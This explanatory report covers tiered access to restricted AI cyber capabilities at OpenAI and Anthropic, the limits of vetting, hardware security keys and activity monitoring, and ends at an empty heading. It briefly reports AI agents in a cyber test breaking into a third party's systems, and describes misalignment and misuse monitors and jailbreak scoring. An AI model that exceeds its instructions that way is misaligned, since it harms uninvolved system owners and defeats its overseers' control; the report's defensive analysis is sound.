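# Monitoring and access controls for dual-use AI tools: hardware security keys, activity detection and their limits

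## What are dual-use AI tools, and how can approved access be misused?

A dual-use AI tool is an AI model, or a product that runs on one, whose abilities can serve both lawful and harmful ends. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, because a model that can find a security flaw in a program is as useful to an intruder as to the owner who wants to fix it. In biology, help with a virus experiment can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. The companies that build and run the leading models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore restrict the strongest of these abilities to people and organisations they have checked. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak access, and Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program. Once a provider has loosened the safeguards on an account, it has to worry about who is actually using the account and for what purpose.

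### One request, two purposes

In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real.

In November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a vulnerability in React Server Components, a free software tool used in some 50 million websites and products, according to The Record. The vulnerability, catalogued as CVE-2025-55182 and nicknamed React2Shell, became public on 3 December, along with a fix. It was rated 10 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could run commands on an affected server without signing in.

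A company that used the tool had to install the fix and then check that it worked. The direct way to check is to run a proof of concept against a test copy of its own system, where the attack should succeed before the fix and fail after it. Attackers wanted the same code to use against companies that had not yet installed the fix. According to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, scanning and break-in attempts began within hours of the announcement, and Amazon's security chief said the next day that several groups linked to the Chinese state were exploiting the flaw. A working exploit was public by that afternoon, as Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed, and a day later there was a ready-made module for Metasploit, a toolkit that both professional testers and criminals use.

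OpenAI later used this flaw to show how its access levels differ. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares one model's responses to the same request for a proof of concept under two sets of safeguards. With the default safeguards, the user gets a warning or a refusal, along with an offer of safer help such as a version scanner. With an approved account, the model writes the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and documentation. When a follow-up request asks for a test of the exploit on a live server at a named address, the approved account's model declines. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, builds the tool and tries it on a local test server.

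The follow-up request does not show who owns the live server, so the model cannot tell from the text it reads whether the test is legitimate. The test is routine professional work if the user owns the server or has the owner's permission, and a break-in otherwise.

The example is mild because attackers had already had access to a public exploit for five months when OpenAI published it in May 2026. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, similarly measures how much an attacker gains over existing tools. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. Restricted access matters most for flaws that nobody else has found and exploits that few people could write.

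### Why providers stopped refusing everyone

The simplest safeguard is to refuse a request. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited, benign, low-risk dual use and high-risk dual use. Prohibited work, such as ransomware and self-spreading malware, helps attackers far more than defenders. Benign work includes secure coding, patching and log analysis. Low-risk dual use includes scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet. High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Security professionals do such work every day, and Anthropic distinguishes legitimate cases from harmful ones by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

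An automated filter that reads only the prompt can't answer either question. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's filters to block high-risk requests until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. The filters also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, as a deliberate safety margin.

That caution makes defenders' work harder. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had complained about earlier models refusing dual-use questions, and four months later Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) still described high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justified a new approach on the grounds that requests are ambiguous. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who plans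 to fix the code or from someone who plans to attack it. The company also expected many other capable models to become widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it wanted defenders to get strong tools first. That argument is commercial as well as public-spirited, but the ambiguity is real. By April, the company had concluded in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

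An approved account is valuable to a thief because an AI model may complete far more offensive security tasks for it than for an ordinary account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks calling for a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the broader of OpenAI's two Daybreak tiers. On red-teaming tasks, which simulate an attack to test an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

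The value of approved access depends on the tier. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of harder requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing sign-in checks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for the Daybreak Red tier, completed 95% of them, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

### The capabilities behind the urgency

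Models improved at this work quickly. One common measure is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's models scored 27% on these exercises in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*.

The company grades the danger on a scale of its own, and two of its terms need exact definitions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It may do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

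- it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention (a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists);
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In OpenAI's shorter version, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before outside release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

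OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating. Two laboratory trials weighed heavily in the decision. In one, staff gave Astra a goal and the source code of a hardened browser, and supervised it for safety without offering technical hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working chain of exploits against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the other, it found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

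The security laboratory Irregular tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers and phones. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI released the model to the public two days after confirming the rating, but at first only a small group could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

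In April, Anthropic had taken a narrower course, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release and giving it to a group that included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, Fortune, 2026). The model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In June, the company added about 150 organisations to the group. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for the general release of models this capable. It also expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so by its own estimate the restriction would do little more than delay wider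 access to such models. By October, vetted applicants could use later Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program.

### Misuse by people and misaligned action by models

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra address both misuse, where a person directs the model towards a harmful end, and misaligned action, where the model does something harmful that no authorised user asked for. Misaligned action has already occurred. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working through a cyber test broke into a third party's systems.

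The owner of an invaded system may see little difference between a person misusing a model and a model exceeding its instructions, but the provider needs a different remedy for each. Trusted-access controls, such as identity checks and security keys, mainly address misuse by people. They do not stop a model from exceeding its instructions, which can happen even when the user is honest. OpenAI runs a separate misalignment monitor for that danger, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it has departed from the user's instructions. The company's misuse monitor looks for prohibited help in requests and answers.

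### Three controls and six ways past them

Before granting access, the provider vets applicants by checking their identity, organisation and purpose. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, an individual shows government-issued photo identification, and an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

Authentication checks whether the person signing in is still the approved user, by requiring proof that they control the credential registered to the account, such as a password. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that are much harder than passwords to copy or steal remotely.

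Monitoring checks what a user is doing. Automated systems read requests and outputs as they pass, and some providers also review an account's behaviour over time. They judge this activity against the user's authorisation, the rules on what a signed-in user may do. Anthropic's basic approval covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug hunting within the rules. Work for clients needs a further approval.

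Each control has a weakness. Vetting assesses applicants only at the time of the check, and people and firms change. Authentication confirms that someone holds the right credential but provides no evidence of good intentions. Monitoring relies on inferring a user's purpose from their activity, which may reveal little about it, as in the React2Shell request.

A session token is data that a browser or app keeps after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again. An API key is a secret string that software uses to call a model. Anyone who copies either one may be able to use the account without going through the sign-in page.

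| Route to unauthorised use | Hypothetical example | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|
| A false identity passes vetting | A criminal group applies in the name of a sham security firm | Vetting, with monitoring as the fallback |
| Theft of an account, session or API key | Malware copies a researcher's session token | Authentication, short-lived sessions and keys, then monitoring |
| An approved user lends or resells access | A consultant rents out the account at night | Authorisation rules against sharing, enforced through monitoring |
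| An approved user turns malicious | A departing employee attacks a former client | Monitoring |
| Work outside the approved scope | A tester probes another company's server without permission | Authorisation rules, enforced through monitoring |
| Entry through a supplier | An intruder breaks into a contractor that holds access for a customer | Vetting and authentication at the supplier, then monitoring |

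Stronger sign-in mainly protects against stolen credentials. It does not stop an approved user who turns malicious or strays outside the agreed scope, because that person signs in with a valid key. A sham firm that has passed vetting can also register its own hardware key. Monitoring therefore appears in every row of the table, and it is the only control listed for malicious insiders. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised accounts, use outside an approved scope, and users who combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into something harmful.

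Resale is harder to define than theft, because some businesses may lawfully pass on the benefits of their access. Anthropic can approve a managed service in which a security firm's staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm that serves customers without that approval can be removed from the programme.

Suppliers complicate all three controls. OpenAI's August expansion allowed companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike to build its cyber models into security products and customer work. This lets more defenders benefit from the models, but it also puts more intermediaries between the provider and the user. OpenAI had warned in April that it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through third-party platforms. An intruder who gets in through a supplier may never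 see the provider's sign-in page, and the first evidence of the break-in may be in the supplier's logs.

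## Who gets restricted cyber capabilities, and on what conditions?

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both divided access to restricted cyber capabilities into tiers. Applicants who defend systems get a moderate loosening of the safeguards. Those whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission can ask for a greater loosening, but they have to prove more. The two companies divide the tiers differently, which matters a good deal to people who work alone.

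### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to reduce refusals, and researchers and teams who wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. In April, OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave a smaller group of vetted companies and researchers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code.

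On 10 August, OpenAI sorted these arrangements into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, for people who write exploits or test live defences. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest of these models in November, trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

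Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI currently requires them to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and register a hardware security key. Red is for businesses and other organisations, though a few individuals hold it by exception. An organisation must apply for Red through its OpenAI account representative. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking company Persona may verify the business before OpenAI itself assesses eligibility and suitability. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Red.

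Approval takes effect only once an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. Anyone who signs in to OpenAI's coding tool Codex with a ChatGPT account must also turn on a setting before making a request. OpenAI limits approved users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not share or resell their access or build it into a product for customers, though a separate partner programme exists for companies that want to do so.

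OpenAI has given Blue users less additional access as its models have improved. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. Only Red changes how those models respond. OpenAI is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users, but for now an independent researcher with Blue approval gets the same refusals as any other customer.

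### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a group whose members it chose itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) named Google and Nvidia among the early members and cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had joined in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the organisations added that month came from 15 countries.

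The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing and accepted applications, but it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, at a single level of access. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to add Mythos-class models. Since 6 October, it has offered three tiers of access, all including recent Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
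|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, ranking and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
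| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual with Defense Access can therefore use Anthropic's strongest restricted models with looser safeguards, but Blue does not offer looser safeguards on OpenAI's strongest restricted models. Neither company lets individuals apply for its tier meant for exploit development.

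For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the applicant:

- An in-house team documents its employer's security programme, for instance with a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It names its leader and approximate size, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supplies certifications, published work or a redacted test report as evidence of skill.
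- A security firm needs only one item in its own name. It can be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalogue, or the authority to assign CVE numbers.
- A smaller firm with none of those must have been in business for at least a year, describe its testing services publicly, employ at least two certified testers, and produce a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months.
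- A government team gives its leader and size, confirms advance authorisation, and supplies the same kind of evidence of skill as an in-house team.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Even a team with Specialized Access, which may test a power grid's defences, may not use the model to damage the grid.

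The separate approval for client work covers one service or product at a time, and a company officer must sign off on each application. Anthropic accepts managed services run by the firm's own staff and defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic explained in August that it makes this distinction because a customer who can only receive a patch or an alert cannot steer the model towards an exploit.

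Cloud companies distribute these models, but the developers decide who gets access. Customers can use the Cyber Verification Program through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon's cloud, but they must apply to Anthropic. Similarly, OpenAI must approve anyone who uses Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock. Google and Microsoft take part in Anthropic's programs both as users and as sales channels.

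Biology and cyber have separate access programmes, because approval for one does not loosen the safeguards on the other. Through Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI gives access to organisations after vetting the institution and its intended use. Approved users can get help that the ordinary safeguards may block, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, but not the highest-risk kinds of assistance. According to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, open to individuals as well as organisations, together with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's biology programme is less open to individuals than its cyber programme, where a lone security researcher can apply for Blue.

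### What approval unlocks

For ordinary accounts, automated filters outside the model screen requests and answers, and the model itself is trained to refuse some requests. At launch, Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained caution in place. Red also gives customers a model trained to be less cautious.

OpenAI measured the difference with its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, the share of harder requests that a model completes. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier Red model, completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. One of OpenAI's example requests is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and reads a browser's saved cookies. The program could be used by a criminal to take over accounts or by a red team to simulate such an attack. Of the models OpenAI compared,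 only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request.

On less extreme work, Blue makes a large difference. In the Astra system card, OpenAI set Astra's completion rates beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Kind of request | Model | Ordinary safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
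| Red teaming | Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The Astra figures come from a test of what Blue could do with that model, but Astra now keeps its standard safeguards for Blue customers. The Sol figures are therefore a better guide to what customers get from Blue approval in practice.

These rates measure how often a model does what someone asks, not how skilled it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. But Sol scored higher on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploit-writing test with the usual limit on the number of steps, OpenAI again found that Sol with Blue did best. Much of the ability is already in the general model, and approval mostly removes the refusals that stop people from using it.

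This benefits legitimate users a great deal. With Blue, both Sol and Astra completed all the vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching tasks in OpenAI's test. At the launch of GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI quoted a technology chief at the security firm SpecterOps, who said the model had finished in under a day some work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to quote this customer, so the account is not neutral, but it is consistent with the completion rates.

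A request to Sol for a proof of concept fails about 19 times in 20 on an ordinary account, whoever sends it. With Blue, such a request succeeds nine times in ten. Safety then depends on the provider admitting the right people and noticing if one of them, or a thief using their account, uses Blue for crime. OpenAI also relies on restrictions on approved use and on legal attestations. These give the company grounds to remove a user or go to court, but an attacker can agree to them as easily as anyone else.

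### The case for differential access

A provider could avoid this burden by refusing everyone. The main argument against refusing everyone is differential access, the idea that a developer should manage access so that defenders gain more from a new capability than attackers do.

Refusing everyone reliably keeps the model from law-abiding defenders but only delays attackers. Criminals can wait for open-weight models to catch up or try to steal a restricted one, and a well-funded state can build its own. When they succeed, defenders will have had no chance to prepare. Releasing the model to everyone avoids that problem but gives it to attackers on the first day. If selected defenders get it early, they can find and repair flaws before others can exploit them.

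Developers should be more selective about who gets a capability the more dangerous it is. It makes sense to release modest capabilities openly and actively encourage their use. Stronger ones call for tiers of access, and a developer might limit the most dangerous to a handful of defenders. Project Glasswing began near the strict end of this range, while Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program are in the middle.

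The developer also has to decide which defenders matter most. That depends partly on how well an organisation can use the tool and keep it safe, and partly on how much damage would follow if attackers got into its systems. The maker of a widely used operating system is a strong candidate on both counts, because one repair protects millions of customers. A small water company may be just as important to the people it supplies but have nobody on staff who could run the model or act on its findings.

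The argument for early access is sound, but it depends on defenders using their head start to fix flaws as well as find them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of one popular operating system, and the kernel's maintainers have to deal with all of them. If rival models arrive before the repairs are finished, early access will have identified many weaknesses but provided limited protection against them.

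There is also a political objection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, and that two AI companies now decide who has it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Selective access also earns the labs money because, as Axios pointed out, they can sell their most capable models while restricting the riskiest uses.

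OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It committed to using clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automating more of the process over time. Its current rules only partly follow that principle. One factor it weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hard to call an objective test because two reasonable reviewers could disagree about it. This factor also favours applicants who are already prominent, though it may well put the tools where they do most good.

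### What the evidence proves

Reviewers have to judge how an applicant will behave in the future from documents they can check today. Anthropic prefers sources it can verify independently, such as a public registry or an issuer's own page, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. This makes forgery harder, but even a genuine document may not show how the applicant will behave.

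Government photo identification, with a live selfie where the provider asks for one, ties an account to a real person. This makes it harder for that person to return under another name after a ban, and investigators will know whom to look for. It doesn't show what the person intends, so it is better at deterring misuse than at predicting it. A company's name, address and registration number provide a weaker check because setting up a company is cheap. The one-year minimum for small testing firms means a sham company takes longer to prepare.

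An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an outside auditor has examined how an organisation manages its security. A certified organisation's accounts may be harder for a thief to reach, but the certificate provides little evidence about what the organisation's own staff will choose to attack.

Professional certifications, conference talks and CVE credits are evidence of skill, but attackers need the same skills. A CVE credit is also some evidence of good conduct, since it usually means that a researcher reported a flaw rather than simply exploiting it, though someone who has reported flaws honestly can still sell the next one. Client references and redacted reports are the most relevant evidence because they show that somebody once gave the firm permission to do this work. An in-house team can confirm that it will have authorisation for every future test, but the reviewer has to rely on its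 word.

The same is true of several conditions on the organisation itself. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they run background checks on staff, among other safeguards. A background check can turn up a criminal record, but it can't reveal a grievance that an employee develops later.

Another gap is that both programmes examine the organisation but leave its administrators to decide which employees get access. Under Red Team Access, administrators may add only members of the team named in the application. Under Defense Access on Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation, with no default limit on their number. One successful application can therefore loosen safeguards for people whose names the provider has never checked.

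Vetting still has some value. Casual abusers are unlikely to hand over a passport, and a criminal group that has to set up a plausible company loses time and leaves evidence.

### Who is left out

Requiring stricter evidence also keeps out some honest people, most clearly independent researchers. Many people who find flaws in other companies' software work alone, often for the rewards companies offer for reporting them. Both programmes admit these researchers to the lower tier, but neither lets them apply for the higher one as individuals, however good their record. The providers have a defensible reason, since an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose, but a person's employment is a poor measure of whether they can be trusted.

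A small firm can meet Anthropic's evidence requirement for Red Team Access with a single recent CVE credit in its name, although this doesn't guarantee approval. A new consultancy without a CVE credit has to wait until its first year is over, and a firm with only one certified tester cannot use the alternative to a CVE credit.

Schools, clinics and local utilities can apply for Defense Access with fairly ordinary paperwork, but many lack the money or specialists to use it. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Finished products and managed services may help these organisations more than direct access would, because someone else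 operates the model and provides the fixes.

An applicant's location can decide the outcome before anyone considers the evidence. OpenAI is taking steps to restrict access by high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. The purpose is clear where a government could compel a local firm to hand over its access. But the restriction also shuts out hospitals and researchers who have no connection with that government and run the same vulnerable software as everyone else. They will still benefit when a vetted team abroad fixes software they share, though not when the flaw is in software only they use. Specialized Access has a milder version of this problem. The US government has a role in the review, so a power company in another country may hesitate to describe its most sensitive testing.

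Some approved users have also lost access without knowing why. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user described receiving the Daybreak Blue welcome email, working normally for a day and then finding the account marked as unverified. Another reported the same problem. These few posts don't show how common the problem is, or whether it was a technical fault or a deliberate decision. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days.

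## How does a hardware security key protect an account?

A hardware security key plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When its owner signs in to a website, the key proves that it holds a secret number without revealing the number. With a password, the user has to send the secret itself, which a convincing fake website can collect.

The proof depends on public-key cryptography. The device generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. Only the private key can produce a valid digital signature on a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, so the website never needs to hold the private key.

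Two standards, together known as FIDO2, make this work across different websites, browsers and devices. WebAuthn governs the exchange between the website and the browser, and CTAP the one between the browser and the security key. The current version of WebAuthn, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became a finished standard in August. Credentials of this kind are called passkeys, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, says three billion are in use.

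### Registration

The user registers the security key once with each site:

1. The site's server sends the browser a random number, known as the challenge, along with the site's domain name (say, example.com) and an identifier for the account.
2. The browser confirms that the page belongs to that domain and passes the request to the security key.
3. The user touches the device to approve the request, and may also have to enter a PIN.
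4. The device creates a new pair of keys for that account and records the domain alongside the private key.
5. The device returns the public key through the browser. The site checks that the reply matches its challenge and its own address, then stores the public key with the account.

Someone who steals the site's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to sign in. The device also creates a different key pair for every site, so two companies can't compare public keys to find out that they share a customer.

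### Sign-in

At each later sign-in, the site sends a fresh challenge. The browser puts the challenge and the true address of the page into a short record called clientDataJSON. It then computes the record's SHA-256 hash, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The security key receives the fingerprint and the site's domain, looks for a private key that it created for that domain, and waits for the user's touch. It then computes:

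signature = Sign(private key, authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientDataJSON))

The symbol ‖ means the security key joins the two pieces end to end. The security key writes authenticatorData itself, so the signature covers evidence from both the browser and the key.

| Piece | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| clientDataJSON | Type | Marks the signature as a sign-in and not a registration |
| clientDataJSON | Challenge | Ties the signature to this one attempt |
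| clientDataJSON | Origin | Gives the address of the page that made the request |
| clientDataJSON | Cross-origin details | Show whether the request came from a page embedded in another site |
| authenticatorData | Hash of the domain (32 bytes) | Shows which site the private key belongs to |
| authenticatorData | Flags (1 byte) | Record whether the user touched the device, whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint, and whether the passkey can be copied |
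| authenticatorData | Counter (4 bytes) | Helps the site notice a cloned device |

The authenticatorData is usually 37 bytes long, so the device signs just 69 bytes. The site checks the signature with its stored public key, then compares the challenge, address and domain with the values it expects. An eavesdropper who records the reply can't reuse it, because the next sign-in has a different challenge.

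The signature counter is a weaker protection. It rises with every signature, so a value that fails to rise may mean that someone has copied the device. It may also mean that the device is faulty or that messages arrived out of order. Even if there is a copy, the counter can't show which device is the original. Some devices have no counter and always report zero.

### Why a fake login page fails

Suppose a security researcher has an approved account at example.com. An attacker builds an identical-looking page at example-login.net and sends the researcher a link. In this adversary-in-the-middle attack, the attacker's server passes everything the researcher enters on the fake page to the real site.

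The attack works if the account uses a password and a texted code. The researcher types the password into the fake page, and the attacker's server enters it on the real one. The real site texts a code to the researcher, who types it into the fake page too. The attacker's server submits the code before it expires, and the real site lets the attacker in. The password and code are both correct, and the site cannot detect that they came through a third party.

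When the researcher uses a security key, the attacker can still fetch a genuine challenge from example.com and pass it to the researcher's browser, but the fake page must name a domain when it requests a signature. If it names example.com, the browser returns an error because that doesn't match the page's actual address. If it names example-login.net, the security key returns an error because it has no private key for that domain. Even if the researcher had registered the device with the fake site, example.com would reject the resulting signature because it would come from a different private key and contain the wrong address.

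The protection works even if the researcher doesn't notice the odd address. That is its main advantage over training people to spot phishing attempts, since even security professionals sometimes click a phishing link when they are tired or busy.

WebAuthn allows one exception to the rule that addresses must match. A company with several domains can publish a list of addresses that may use the same passkey. The browser fetches the list from the company's own domain, so an attacker would need to control that domain to add a fake site.

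Many accounts still accept a password as a backup, which is a larger weakness. On an ordinary ChatGPT account with a passkey, the user can select "Try another method" and sign in with a password. A fake page could display a message that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password. Adding a security key therefore protects an account much less if the weaker sign-in methods remain available.

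### Synced and hardware-backed passkeys

A passkey can be stored in software as well as on a security key. Services such as Apple's iCloud Keychain copy passkeys between a user's devices, so a passkey created on a phone also works on a laptop. Both synced and hardware-backed passkeys resist phishing because the browser checks the site's address and the signature covers that address.

A synced passkey depends on the security of the cloud account that copies it between devices. An attacker who takes over that account and passes its checks for adding a device may remotely obtain a working copy of the passkey. The private key on a hardware security key can't leave the device, so the attacker would have to steal the device.

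Sites can check two flags in WebAuthn's authenticatorData. One shows whether a passkey can be copied, and the other shows whether a backup currently exists. The device sets the first flag when it creates the passkey and can't change it afterwards. If neither flag is on, the passkey should exist on only one device.

To meet OpenAI's Daybreak requirement, an individual needs a separate physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not count, even though some phones and laptops can hold a passkey in a protected chip and never copy it.

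Hardware also makes an approved account harder to share. Someone selling access could give a buyer a copy of a synced passkey, if their password manager allowed sharing, and keep using the original. With a hardware-backed passkey, they would have to hand over the device or approve the buyer's sign-ins themselves. Yubico (2026), which makes YubiKey security keys, argued that OpenAI's rule disrupts the criminal trade in compromised accounts. Yubico profits from the rule, but its claim is plausible.

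### How a site can check the device

The flags are only as trustworthy as the device that sets them. A program could imitate a security key, store its private keys in an ordinary file and report that nobody can copy them. A site that needs better evidence can use attestation, a signed statement about the device.

The manufacturer installs a separate private key in the device solely to prove which model it is. When the user registers with a site, the device uses this key to sign the new public key, the model's identification number and a fingerprint of the browser's record, which includes the challenge. It also sends a certificate that links the signature to the manufacturer. The site verifies the certificate and looks up the model, for example in the FIDO Alliance's metadata service, to check how well that model protects its private keys.

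The signature makes the model number credible, since any program could copy the number alone. To protect privacy, manufacturers commonly install the same attestation key in a batch of devices, so a site can identify the model but can't use the key to track one device across sites. But anyone who extracted the key from one device could make fake devices that appear to belong to that batch.

An individual can use a security key with Daybreak only if the exact model has current FIDO2 certification, its private keys cannot be exported, and OpenAI can verify its attestation (signed information about the model) at registration. Some browsers ask the user's permission before sharing this information, and the check fails if the user declines. Certification is not always enough. OpenAI currently excludes two FIDO2 models, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

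Attestation shows what kind of device created the passkey, but nothing about who owns the device.

It is also unclear how often Daybreak users need the device. OpenAI lets them keep other passkeys, including synced ones, and has them choose which hardware keys they will "use for Daybreak" in a separate setup step. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* described the device as protecting later logins, but OpenAI's help pages do not specify whether every sign-in to an approved account must use it. If a synced passkey is enough to sign in and turn on Daybreak, an attacker who copies that passkey does not need the device, and the requirement provides much less protection than it appears to.

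### NIST's assurance levels

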